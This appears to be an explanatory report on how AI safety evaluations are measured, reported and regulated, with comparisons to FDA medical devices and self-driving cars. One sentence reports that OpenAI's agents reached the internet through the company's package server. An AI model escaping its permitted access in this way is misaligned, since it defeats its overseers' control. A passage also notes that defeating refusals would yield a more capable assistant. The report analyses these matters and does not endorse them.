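Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a *generalized linear mixed model*, a statistical model long used in other fields. In a simple version, every AI model has an ability and every question has a difficulty, and the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer is the ability minus the difficulty. An AI model with an ability of 1 would have a 73 percent chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly, and a 27 percent chance on one of difficulty 2. The team fitted the mixed model to the results of 22 AI models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, the mixed model gave similar scores to simple averaging but narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the questions, which testers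 can partly check.

The method can also show whether scores vary because a model answers inconsistently or because some questions are harder than others. AI models averaged about 83 percent on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems. They tended to get a given table problem consistently right or wrong, but were more likely to change their answer to the same logic problem, so a second try would be more useful on the logic set.

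AISI's HiBayES software takes a Bayesian approach to the same problem and is intended partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 results. It groups runs by task and tasks by subject area, and estimates all the levels together. If a model has attempted only four tasks in one area, its results in related areas help to estimate its rate there. This *partial pooling* makes estimates from small samples more stable. It could also mislead in a safety test, because the estimate for one exceptional dangerous skill might be pulled down towards the model's ordinary performance elsewhere. Testers should therefore report the raw counts as well.

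Such methods are needed even with Miller's adjustment for related questions. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests with grouped questions, his adjusted intervals were still too narrow, and only a Bayesian model of the groups gave intervals that contained the true value about as often as they should. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that methods that ignore the grouping can produce false differences between AI models, and that Bayesian models of the groups gave the most stable estimates on a test of agents.

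Researchers still disagree about which method to use. A Bayesian analysis needs a *prior*, a statement of which rates are plausible before the test, and a developer could choose one that favours its own model. Bowyer and colleagues avoid this by treating all rates as equally plausible beforehand. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents the software tool evalstats, uses non-Bayesian methods but acknowledges that Bayesian ones are in some ways better suited to small samples. For ten runs of a dangerous task, publishing an interval matters more than which sound method is used to calculate it.

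### How often evaluators publish intervals

Most evaluators don't publish a measure of uncertainty. Bean and colleagues found that only 16 percent of benchmark articles did, and Luettgau and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most evaluation reports gave scores without one. Practice may have improved since.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, in discussing the 16 percent, that a missing interval doesn't make a result wrong. A 40-point lead on 1,000 varied questions is convincing without one. Some developers have also published intervals that were too narrow. Miller thinks this is probably true of the intervals for the reading tests in Meta's Llama 3 report, because Meta treated questions about the same passage as independent.

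Readers can often work out a rough interval if a report gives the number of runs and failures. For rare events, the standard error of a count is about its square root. For example, OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks produced 34 flags for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference of 39 has a standard error of about √(34 + 73) ≈ 10, so luck is an unlikely explanation if the flags were independent. The evidence would be weaker if one unusual kind of task accounted for many of Sol's flags, and readers would need OpenAI's task-by-task results to check this.

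## What developers report, and whether earlier promises were kept

Readers can check a result only with the details a developer publishes. If a developer reports in a system card only that a model answered 30 percent of a set of virology questions correctly, readers have little basis for judging the developer's conclusion that the model would be of little help to someone making a virus.

The reader needs to know which version of the model produced the score and whether its safeguards were on. An earlier checkpoint may be weaker than the released model. Safeguards can also lower the score. Suppose a model scored 30 percent, but refused 40 percent of the questions and the testers counted refusals as wrong. It got half of the questions it answered right, so someone who defeats the refusals would have a much better assistant than the score suggests. The reader also needs to know which harness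 the testers used, since the model might have done better with a search tool.

The number of questions and runs determines how much chance could have affected the score. If a model scores 30 percent on 50 questions asked once each, the 95 percent interval extends from under 20 to over 40 percent, and the developer should report this interval. A human baseline can reverse the conclusion drawn from a score. Leading virologists averaged 22 percent on parts of SecureBio's test, so a model that scored 30 percent on the same questions would have beaten them, even though 30 percent sounds low on its own.

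Finally, the reader needs to know who ran the test. The Canadian government post *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED) points out that developers, outside evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers differ in their interests and disclosure habits.

### The STREAM checklist

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turns questions like these into a reporting standard for benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. It draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and includes a three-page template that developers can fill in.

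Much of the checklist covers how testers built and scored the test. A developer should give the number of questions, show an example with the model's response, and explain how it created the grading rules. If people graded the answers, the developer should report how often they agreed. If a model graded them, the developer should say whether anyone checked its grades against those of humans or other automated graders.

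The most demanding items are about interpretation. The developer should explain what result would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, what would prove its conclusion wrong, and whether it wrote this down in advance. It should also disclose how long its staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they had any notable disagreements. Readers can guess few of these details from a score. A finding of "no serious risk" deserves less trust if the staff had only an afternoon to reach it or if half of them objected.

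Even a well-meant change to a test can mislead readers who don't know about it. When OpenAI tested its o3 model, it made the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a laboratory benchmark, open-ended so that the test would be harder and more realistic. This probably improved the test, but the new scores aren't comparable with older ones from the multiple-choice version.

STREAM assesses the report, not the test, so a developer could satisfy every item by clearly describing a bad test. This still helps readers see that the test is bad. But a checklist gives them little protection against a company that lies. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests as a warning, and a clearer report on those tests would only have made them more convincing.

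The standard appears to still be at version 1. It includes preliminary guidance on trials with people, but its scored criteria don't cover hacking or conduct, the areas that produced much of the important evidence of 2026. McCaslin and colleagues think the standard would be fairly simple to extend to other dangerous abilities.

### Three companies against the list

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each contained useful details that the others lacked, and when one company can publish a detail without harm, its rivals usually can too. All three reports were weak on examples of test material and on the conditions under which testers had elicited the model's best performance. The companies wrote the reports before STREAM existed, so the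 gaps don't show that anyone ignored it.

The companies' later documents are also uneven. Anthropic said its case for Claude Opus 5 rested partly on its assessment of another model, Claude Fable 5, so a reader has to examine both. OpenAI published Astra's results in instalments while work on the model continued, so it is more important to match each result to the checkpoint tested. Google split its account of Gemini 3 between a short model card and a separate report on its thresholds, and the card alone is not enough to judge the safety decision.

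Anthropic stated that its additional *safeguards* were off when it tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, so readers know that the result does not describe the finished product. OpenAI's own work on ARC-AGI-3 showed that two *harness* settings could triple a score, though the harness is easy to overlook because it can seem like a technicality.

OpenAI gave enough information about the number of runs in its simulation of coding work for readers to roughly estimate the uncertainty. It often used its previous model as the baseline for Astra. That comparison shows progress but not whether Astra is better than a skilled human attacker, which matters more for a threshold.

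Google named the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research among the testers of Gemini 3. Naming testers helps, but readers also need to know what access and how much time they had. For example, knowing that SecureBio had four business days with Astra helps a reader judge the strength of its findings more than knowing SecureBio's name does.

### Standards from NIST and ISO

Besides its statistical guidance, NIST is working on guidance for the tests themselves. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST introduced a first draft of the guidance, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until March 31. The draft covers choosing an evaluation's objectives and benchmarks, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff, but also for people who read evaluation reports before buying a system.

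*NIST benchmark reliability*, a response from Princeton, argued that accuracy is not enough and that evaluators should treat reliability as an objective from the start. The objection is sound, since an agent that works unattended needs to perform consistently as well as having a good average.

NIST does not appear to have finalised the draft. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government institutes that test AI, still linked to the draft in its guide to automated evaluations. Both documents are voluntary and fairly narrow. The NAAIMES guide does not cover red teaming, the interpretation of results or the problems specific to testing agents, so it gives developers no guidance on most of what AISI did in its audit of Astra.

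NIST has since begun to fill one of the gaps. On November 24, 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, to run until February 22. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term the US government now prefers.)

Companies sometimes point to standards from ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks, and how it audits and corrects itself. An accredited auditor can certify that a company meets these requirements, and Anthropic announced such a certificate in January 2025. The certificate covers the company's management system, so it does not mean that a particular model passed a safety test, that the company's tests are rigorous, or that it set its thresholds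 sensibly.

The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers the testing of AI systems. Part 2, a technical specification published in 2025, explains how to apply existing software testing standards to these systems, and ISO has planned further parts, including one on red teaming. The series gives testers common methods and terms but no pass mark for safety, so when a company claims to have followed it, readers still need to see the test results.

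### When the claim grows and the evidence shrinks

In their May 2026 position paper on NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that developers disclose least about their most important claims, a pattern they call the "evidential inversion". A researcher who claims a new record in image recognition usually releases the code, the model and a fixed test set. A developer that reports how often its model refuses harmful requests often gives only the total. A company that announces that red teamers found its model gave no dangerous help with weapons typically publishes a paragraph of prose without the test protocol. The paper rates the reproducibility of a system card's overall conclusion about risk to society as "near zero".

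Vishwarupe and colleagues made these ratings by judgement rather than by counting disclosures in a sample of reports. They drew on evidence such as the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gave developers an average of 40 points out of 100 and found that none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. The pattern is believable, but it does not necessarily mean that developers are being dishonest. A test of whether a model helps with weapons contains more dangerous material than a test of image recognition, so even an honest developer would publish less of it.

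Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview, and AISI and CETaS, a British research centre, published their own evaluations. Even this good disclosure fell short, because key parts of the risk assessment were redacted and outsiders could not reproduce the main safety findings.

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to require every paper that makes safety claims about a frontier model to include an inventory of those claims. For each claim, researchers would state which checkpoint they tested, in what environment, with which components, and what uncertainty remains. In the paper's invented example, a developer claims that its model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 prompts. The inventory shows that the testers relaxed the model's refusals, which makes the claim stronger. It also shows that they never estimated the grader's error rate and gave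 the model no agent tools, so the claim doesn't extend to the model's use as an agent.

The researchers would also have to choose one of three levels of disclosure.

| Level | Who can examine the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, with enough material to rerun the test | A full empirical conclusion |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong but qualified conclusion |
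| Restricted | Nobody outside | Background only, not a claim that a model is below a threshold or fit for release |

The best idea in the proposal is in the last row, which lets a developer keep all its evidence secret only if it also drops the conclusion that the evidence was meant to support. At present a company can withhold all its evidence and still announce that its model is below a threshold.

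The plan would begin by adding to the conference's checklist. In the second year, a panel of five to seven people from universities and government institutes would review up to five papers in confidence. In the third year, accepted papers would carry a label showing their level of disclosure, and the conference could reject papers submitted with bad-faith requests for confidentiality.

The main weakness is that NeurIPS controls only the papers that researchers submit to it. Developers publish most claims about a release in system cards on their own websites, and no company is going to delay a launch until a conference accepts its paper. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the legitimacy of peer review. That is true of their research, but it gives them little reason to submit a system card. The three levels would be more effective if governments or large customers adopted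 them, and they could do so without waiting for NeurIPS. (Some laws already require developers to publish parts of this information.)

### What developers have good reason to withhold

A full account of a biological test could help the people the test is meant to guard against, because the questions show which steps are difficult and the best answers show how to overcome them. STREAM therefore lets developers leave out hazardous details if they give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. This protects the public better than publishing everything or publishing nothing, though readers have to trust the body's competence.

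Publishing test questions also spoils the test. Scale AI, a company that makes training data and evaluations, developed DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions, with NIST's AI centre. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the questions had to be ones no model had seen before (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). A testing programme that NIST launched in July 2026 also keeps the test data from developers until the evaluation, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A report on a secret test can still be informative. Scale has described the kind of questions it asks, the fields they cover and the range of scores.

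Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold test details. A competitor could learn something from a developer's harness or from the prompts that get the best results from a model. But it would gain almost nothing from knowing that the testers ran 300 trials, that the safeguards were off, or that the interval was 12 to 20 percent. Most of what a reader needs is neither hazardous nor commercially valuable, so these reasons don't justify omitting it.

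Much of the remaining conflict is about timing, and developers could reduce it by disclosing in stages. On release day, a developer would publish the basic facts about each test, along with an independent body's statement on anything the developer had withheld. After fixing a weakness in its safeguards, the developer would publish the attack that exposed the weakness, as software companies do with security flaws. When a test became too easy to be useful, the developer would release the questions so that others could look for mistakes. Questions about making viruses would stay confidential even then, because the answers would still be dangerous.

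Independent confidential reviewers are hard to find, because few people understand these tests well and many of those who do have worked with the companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude anyone who had collaborated with the developer in the previous five years and keep a log of who had seen the material. The exclusion seems necessary, but it would leave even fewer qualified reviewers.

### How companies kept the White House commitments

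*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether 16 companies had kept their promises to the Biden administration. It divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company used outside red teamers, and most indicators stayed close to the original wording. A company got one point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Press reports and leaks did not count.

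Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team then discussed the rest. That agreement is only moderate, because companies met about half of the indicators and two people scoring at random in the same proportions would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments, which is plausible, since it is hard to say what counts as "advancing privacy".

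The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, and Apple, which joined a year after the first group, came last with 13 percent.

| Commitment | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Average of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | 100% | 100% | 67% | 35% |
| Sharing information on risks | 100% | 100% | 75% | 53% |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 67% | 67% | 33% | 17% or 23% |
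| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 100% | 100% | 50% | 34% |
| Public reporting | 100% | 71% | 86% | 64% |
| All 30 indicators | 80% | 83% | 77% | 53% |

The overall ranking is a poor guide to safety testing, because it gives a programme to educate students as much weight as outside red teaming. Anthropic did at least as well as OpenAI on every commitment in the table, but came second overall, by a single indicator, because it scored lower on research into societal risks and scored zero on addressing society's greatest challenges.

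All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to market them, but only five published safety evaluations. Google was one of the five and lost only one point on public reporting. It lost that point because Wang and colleagues found no adequate report of the adversarial tests it had used to decide whether a model was fit for release.

Some of the averages are less reliable than they look. Companies averaged 92 percent for marking AI-generated images and sound, but many got full marks because they didn't generate either. The average for protecting model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a model) is 17 percent in the paper's summary and 23 percent in its results, because Palantir gets no points for this commitment in one place and all three in the other. Outsiders can spot the discrepancy because Wang and colleagues published every score, which most developers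 don't do for their own tests.

A zero in this study means that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence. The company may have broken its promise, or it may have kept it without publishing enough evidence, since only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. A company may also have good reasons not to describe how it guards its models against theft. But at least one company earned a point for each of the three indicators on this subject, so some disclosure must be possible.

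Public documents can also make a company look better than it is. A company earns the same point for outside red teaming whether the testers had two days or three months, and it may describe a practice that its staff don't follow. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The first companies to sign scored higher than the later ones (69 percent on average, compared with about 45 percent), but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices were already closer to the commitments.

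They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as success and require companies to report on their progress, perhaps after six months. These requirements would have removed most of the guesswork from their own study.

### Google's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, without a model card. In 2023, it had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models, including the safety evaluations. Google published the card 22 days after the release, on April 16, and critics complained that it contained little about the safety tests.

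Before the card came out, Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, said that Google considered the release experimental, had already tested the model for safety, and would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping them.

Google published the card two months before general availability in June, so it did better than Doshi had promised. But the commitment was about public releases, and labelling a model "experimental" doesn't reduce what the public can do with it. If the label were enough, a company could postpone its report for as long as it kept the label on. The 22-day delay also matters because a report is most useful when people are deciding whether to rely on a model, and many had already decided about Gemini 2.5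 Pro by the time the card appeared.

### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, grades companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. A panel of independent experts reviews the evidence and assigns letter grades. In the winter 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while the other five companies were in the D range. No company got better than a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses humans.

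The panel can assess quality, which a count of yes-or-no indicators doesn't measure, and the institute also sends the companies a questionnaire. But the grades depend more on the experts' opinions, and an institute that has called for a pause in AI development may choose experts who share its concerns. The companies rank in a similar order to the one Wang and colleagues found, with the same three at the top. This makes the ranking more credible, but the two studies rely on many of the same documents, so any mistake in those documents would affect both.

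Neither method can detect problems that a company has not noticed or has not disclosed. By May 26, 2026, OpenAI's agents had reached the internet through the company's package server. Anyone grading OpenAI that June from its public documents would have found a detailed safety framework, long system cards and a list of outside testers, and would probably have given it one of the highest marks in the industry.

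## How testing is judged for medical software and self-driving cars

Makers of general-purpose models mostly decide for themselves what to test and what to publish. Companies in medical software and self-driving cars have less freedom. In the United States, a company generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell software that helps diagnose patients, and companies that run self-driving cars must report their crashes to the government. Testers in both fields also know what the product is for, which makes their work much easier.

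A hypothetical program that looks for bleeding in brain scans catches 95 percent of bleeds and wrongly flags 10 percent of scans without one. In an emergency department where 50 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, about a third of its alarms are correct. In a clinic where only 10 of every 1,000 do, about 9 percent are correct, and doctors may start to ignore them. Nobody can say how useful the program is without knowing where people will use it. Once the maker has named the patients, the users and the decision the program supports, a regulator can ask for a test on similar patients.

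### The FDA's routes to market

A medical device can reach the American market by three main routes. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, a study of the FDA's list of AI devices, counted 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026.

| Route | What the maker has to show | AI authorisations |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market | 1,553 (96.2%) |
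| De Novo | A new kind of device, with no equivalent to compare it with, is safe and effective | 40 (2.5%) |
| Premarket approval | A high-risk device is safe and effective, under the strictest review | 21 (1.3%) |

For a 510(k) clearance, a maker can often rely on how accurately its software reads stored scans, without running a trial to find out whether patients do better. Equivalence to an older device is a reasonable standard for a small change to a proven product. But *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) points out that the older device may itself have had little evidence behind it, and that later devices cleared by comparison with it then have the same gap. Anthropic's comparison of Claude Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5 carried a similar risk.

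Unlike a hip implant, medical software can be retrained after the FDA has authorised it. The FDA deals with this problem through a *predetermined change control plan*. In its application, the maker lists the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what result the new version must reach. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

The maker of the brain-scan program might plan to retrain it for a new model of scanner. In a change control plan, the maker would promise to release the new version only if it still caught at least 95 percent of bleeds in a set of scans kept out of training. The maker and the regulator would agree on that pass mark before either had seen the new version's score, whereas Anthropic could reword its CB-2 threshold by itself. Finding tumours as well would be a different use, so it would need a new authorisation.

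### How many devices have evidence from patients

Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for clinical evidence on all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. They searched the medical literature automatically and followed links to registered trials from the FDA's summaries. They linked only 34 devices (2.5 percent) to a registered trial. Twelve had posted results, and three had been tested on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to manage daily life. Most of the trials measured accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit. Three of the trials were in radiology, which accounted for 1,059 of the devices.

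The method misses any trial that the FDA's summaries don't link to, so the true number is probably higher. Abulibdeh and colleagues also acknowledge that makers send the FDA reports that the public never sees. A missing publication is therefore weak evidence that a device is unsafe, but it prevents a hospital from checking.

The figure is less alarming under a broader definition of evidence. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a review of 903 devices authorised up to August 2024, in which 24 percent had no clinical performance study. Most of the others had at best a weak one, since only 8 percent of the investigations followed patients forward in time and 2 percent were randomised trials. The article also reports that devices authorised without clinical validation were 2.8 times as likely to be recalled. This association may not be causal, because companies that skip clinical studies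 may be careless in other ways too.

Medical software can be accurate without helping patients, for much the same reason that high virology scores did not predict success in Active Site's laboratory. An accurate alarm about a bleed helps a patient only if a doctor sees it in time and acts differently because of it.

### Reporting guidelines

Medical researchers have long used checklists for reporting trials, and have extended several to AI. CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials of treatments or tests that involve AI. Researchers who follow it report the usual items, plus which version of the algorithm they used, how they handled missing or poor-quality inputs, what skill the users needed, how the output affected the decision, and any analysis of the algorithm's errors. Its companion, SPIRIT-AI, covers the trial plan, so readers can compare what the researchers intended with what they did.

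TRIPOD+AI is for studies that develop or test a model to predict something about a patient, such as their risk of a stroke. Researchers who follow it describe where the patients' data came from, how they chose the sample size, how uncertain the results are and whether the model works equally well for different groups. Studies often leave out the comparison between groups; only 9 of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found reported any results by subgroup.

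STREAM covers similar details for biological and chemical tests of general-purpose models, but it has no counterpart to CONSORT-AI's items on users. Developers could borrow those items for uplift trials, where the participants' skill also affects the result. The medical guidelines are voluntary, though, and researchers follow them unevenly. In one review of heart-scan software, average compliance with CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging, was 63 percent (*Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*).

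### How many miles would prove a car safe

With self-driving cars, the obvious test is to drive them and count the crashes. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the think tank RAND, worked out how far the cars would have to go. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a car has a probability F of a fatal failure in each mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, this has to fall to 5 percent:

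n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

This applies the 3/n rule for trials without failures, counting each mile as a trial. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to complete the test, and a single death would extend it.

Since real cars will be involved in some deaths, Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to measure its death rate to within 20 percent. This measurement requires about 96 deaths ((1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96). At the rate for human drivers, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving for the same 100 cars.

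*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) quotes another RAND estimate, that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20 percent improvement on human drivers. It objects that such estimates rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This matters little at 5 billion miles, because even the improved car would be involved in about 44 deaths. It matters more for a much safer car. For a car that prevents 80 percent of deaths, the same formula gives about 78 million miles, which can't be right, because even a car with no deaths would need 275 million.

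Reported injuries are far more common than deaths, at 77 per 100 million miles, so researchers can detect a difference in injury rates after a fleet has driven a few million miles. They therefore compare injuries and less serious crashes first.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) appears to be its most recent peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles. The human benchmark comes from police crash reports and state mileage records for the areas where Waymo operates. Of the eleven crash types, Waymo's rate was furthest below the human benchmark for collisions between vehicles at intersections.

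Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles driven up to June 2026, though the new totals have not been peer reviewed. It reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The reduction varies by type of crash.

| Crashes with any injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
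| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

These figures ignore fault, so a Waymo car that another driver hits from behind counts as well.

The human benchmark is harder to measure accurately than Waymo's own crash count, because people don't report every crash. Waymo assumes that 32 percent of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the benchmark to match. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 percent lower. Waymo also gives more weight to human crashes in the districts where its cars drive most, but it can't adjust for time of day.

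The comparison leaves out motorways and doesn't show how the cars perform in snow, which these cities rarely get. It also combines miles from many versions of the software, so a recent version could be worse than the average. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it without being as safe as a careful, sober driver. However, an insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo found a similar advantage over people driving the newest cars, with 86 percent fewer claims for property damage and 90 percent fewer for injuries.

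Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. Its mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure applies only if there have been no deaths, and it uses the national death rate for all roads, which is the wrong benchmark for city streets.

An outside study supports the main finding. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same four cities. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and trivial incidents, then judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68 percent fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer with injuries, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The overall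 reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its crash rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate.

IIHS could do this only for Waymo, because companies have to report crashes but not miles driven, and Waymo's competitors don't volunteer their mileage. Researchers can partly get around this by comparing the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company that files reports. But the mix can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than people do.

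### Simulations, test tracks and the UN regulation

Road miles come too late to justify the first drive without a human driver, so developers need other evidence. On a closed track, testers can send a child-sized dummy out from behind a parked van at forty different speeds. In a simulation, they can vary the scene thousands of times, but the reliability of the results depends on how realistically the simulated pedestrians and drivers behave.

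Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is good evidence that the software avoids familiar human mistakes, but the test can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make, because it uses only crashes that human drivers had.

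Developers combine such results in a safety case, and road miles then add to the confidence they already have. A researcher replying to RAND makes this point in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, and warns that the final confidence depends heavily on the starting one. Suppose a car is either ten times safer than human drivers or twice as dangerous, and earlier tests put the chance that it is dangerous at 10 percent. After 100 million miles without a death, that chance falls to about 1.4 percent. If the earlier tests had put it at 50 percent, it would fall to about 11 percent.

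The United Nations has taken this approach in its first rules on fully driverless vehicles. Its vehicle forum adopted the rules on June 24, 2026, and based them on a safety case and a company safety management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A parallel technical regulation calls for virtual, track and road tests, plus monitoring after deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

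The main regulation, No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on July 30, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology" (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

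### What carries over to general-purpose models

IIHS's problem with missing mileage also applies to AI agents. A count of incidents, such as the one by California's attorney general, can't show whether agents are becoming safer unless developers also publish how many tasks the agents ran, as Anthropic did for its evaluations. Developers could also adopt change control plans, agreeing on pass marks with an outside body before they train a new version.

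A developer can recover most of the advantages of a defined use by building a narrower product. In 2025 Prof Valmed became the first product based on a large language model to get European approval as a moderate-risk medical device. It uses a ChatGPT model to search a curated collection of medical guidelines and literature, so testers know what kind of questions to ask it and where the answers should come from.

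The underlying general-purpose model has no such limits. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not approved medical devices, yet doctors use them. In 2026, 72 percent of physicians reported using AI in their practice, much of it consumer tools, according to *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*. Some rules, including the EU's duties for high-risk systems, depend on the use a maker declares. A model can easily fall outside those rules when its maker declares no particular use and customers decide how to use it.

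Crash statistics also have no good equivalent for a general-purpose model. Miles driven in Phoenix are reasonably alike, but testers can't learn how a model will respond to a request for a nerve agent from its responses to a million requests for recipes. There is no average human record for a model to beat across all its tasks. A model also has to withstand deliberate attacks, while few people try to make a taxi crash.

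### Approval before release

One argument for requiring developers to get approval before they release a powerful model is that it would put the burden of proof on them. A drug company has to show that its product works before selling it, normally in large randomised trials. With a general-purpose model, outsiders mostly have to show that something is wrong after its release. Requiring approval would also take the final decision away from people whose employer wants to launch. It would be most valuable for models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies the way a manufacturer can recall a faulty scan reader.

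Opponents can answer that approval is only as good as the test behind it. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, but patients can find published proof of benefit for very few of them. A regulator of general-purpose models would have even less evidence, because many of the quick tests are now too easy for the models and a laboratory trial takes a year. Its approval might reassure the public without protecting it. Approval at release would also have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

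Delay can also cause harm. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. This argument depends on knowing that the cars are slightly safer, and Kalra and Paddock showed that test drives can't establish that for deaths. It also depends on what the new product replaces. Until self-driving cars arrive, people rely on human drivers, who kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. Delaying a new chatbot mostly means that people keep using the old one, though the delay could do more harm to those defending against hackers.

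Kalra and Paddock recommended rules that adapt as the technology develops. Approval in stages would be one way to do this. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin over the next four years, so each city could provide evidence for the next. A regulator could approve an AI model for a few thousand vetted users, then widen access as reports came in. OpenAI already does something like this with Astra's hacking functions, but it decides for itself when to widen access.

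Stages work for failures that are common enough to appear early and small enough to fix, but not for help with a new biological weapon, where the first failure could be the catastrophe. The case for prior approval is strong for dangers like that, even though the tests are poor. A regulator would have to treat a danger it can't rule out as real, as OpenAI did with Astra.

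## What laws and government agreements require

The European Union requires developers to test their most capable models to a high standard, while California requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it. Neither requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a general-purpose model. If a developer's framework calls for only an afternoon of tests for help with biological weapons, the developer could comply in California by running those tests and describing them honestly, but in the EU it would have to match the best current methods. The US government relies on voluntary agreements with companies.

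| Instrument | What it demands about testing | Outside check | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | State-of-the-art evaluation and red teaming of models with systemic risk | Yes under the Code of Practice, with two exemptions | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Tests of high-risk systems against thresholds set beforehand | Depends on the product | December 2027 or August 2028 |
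| California, SB 53 | Publishing a framework and following it | Not required | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publishing a framework and following it | Not required | January 2027 |
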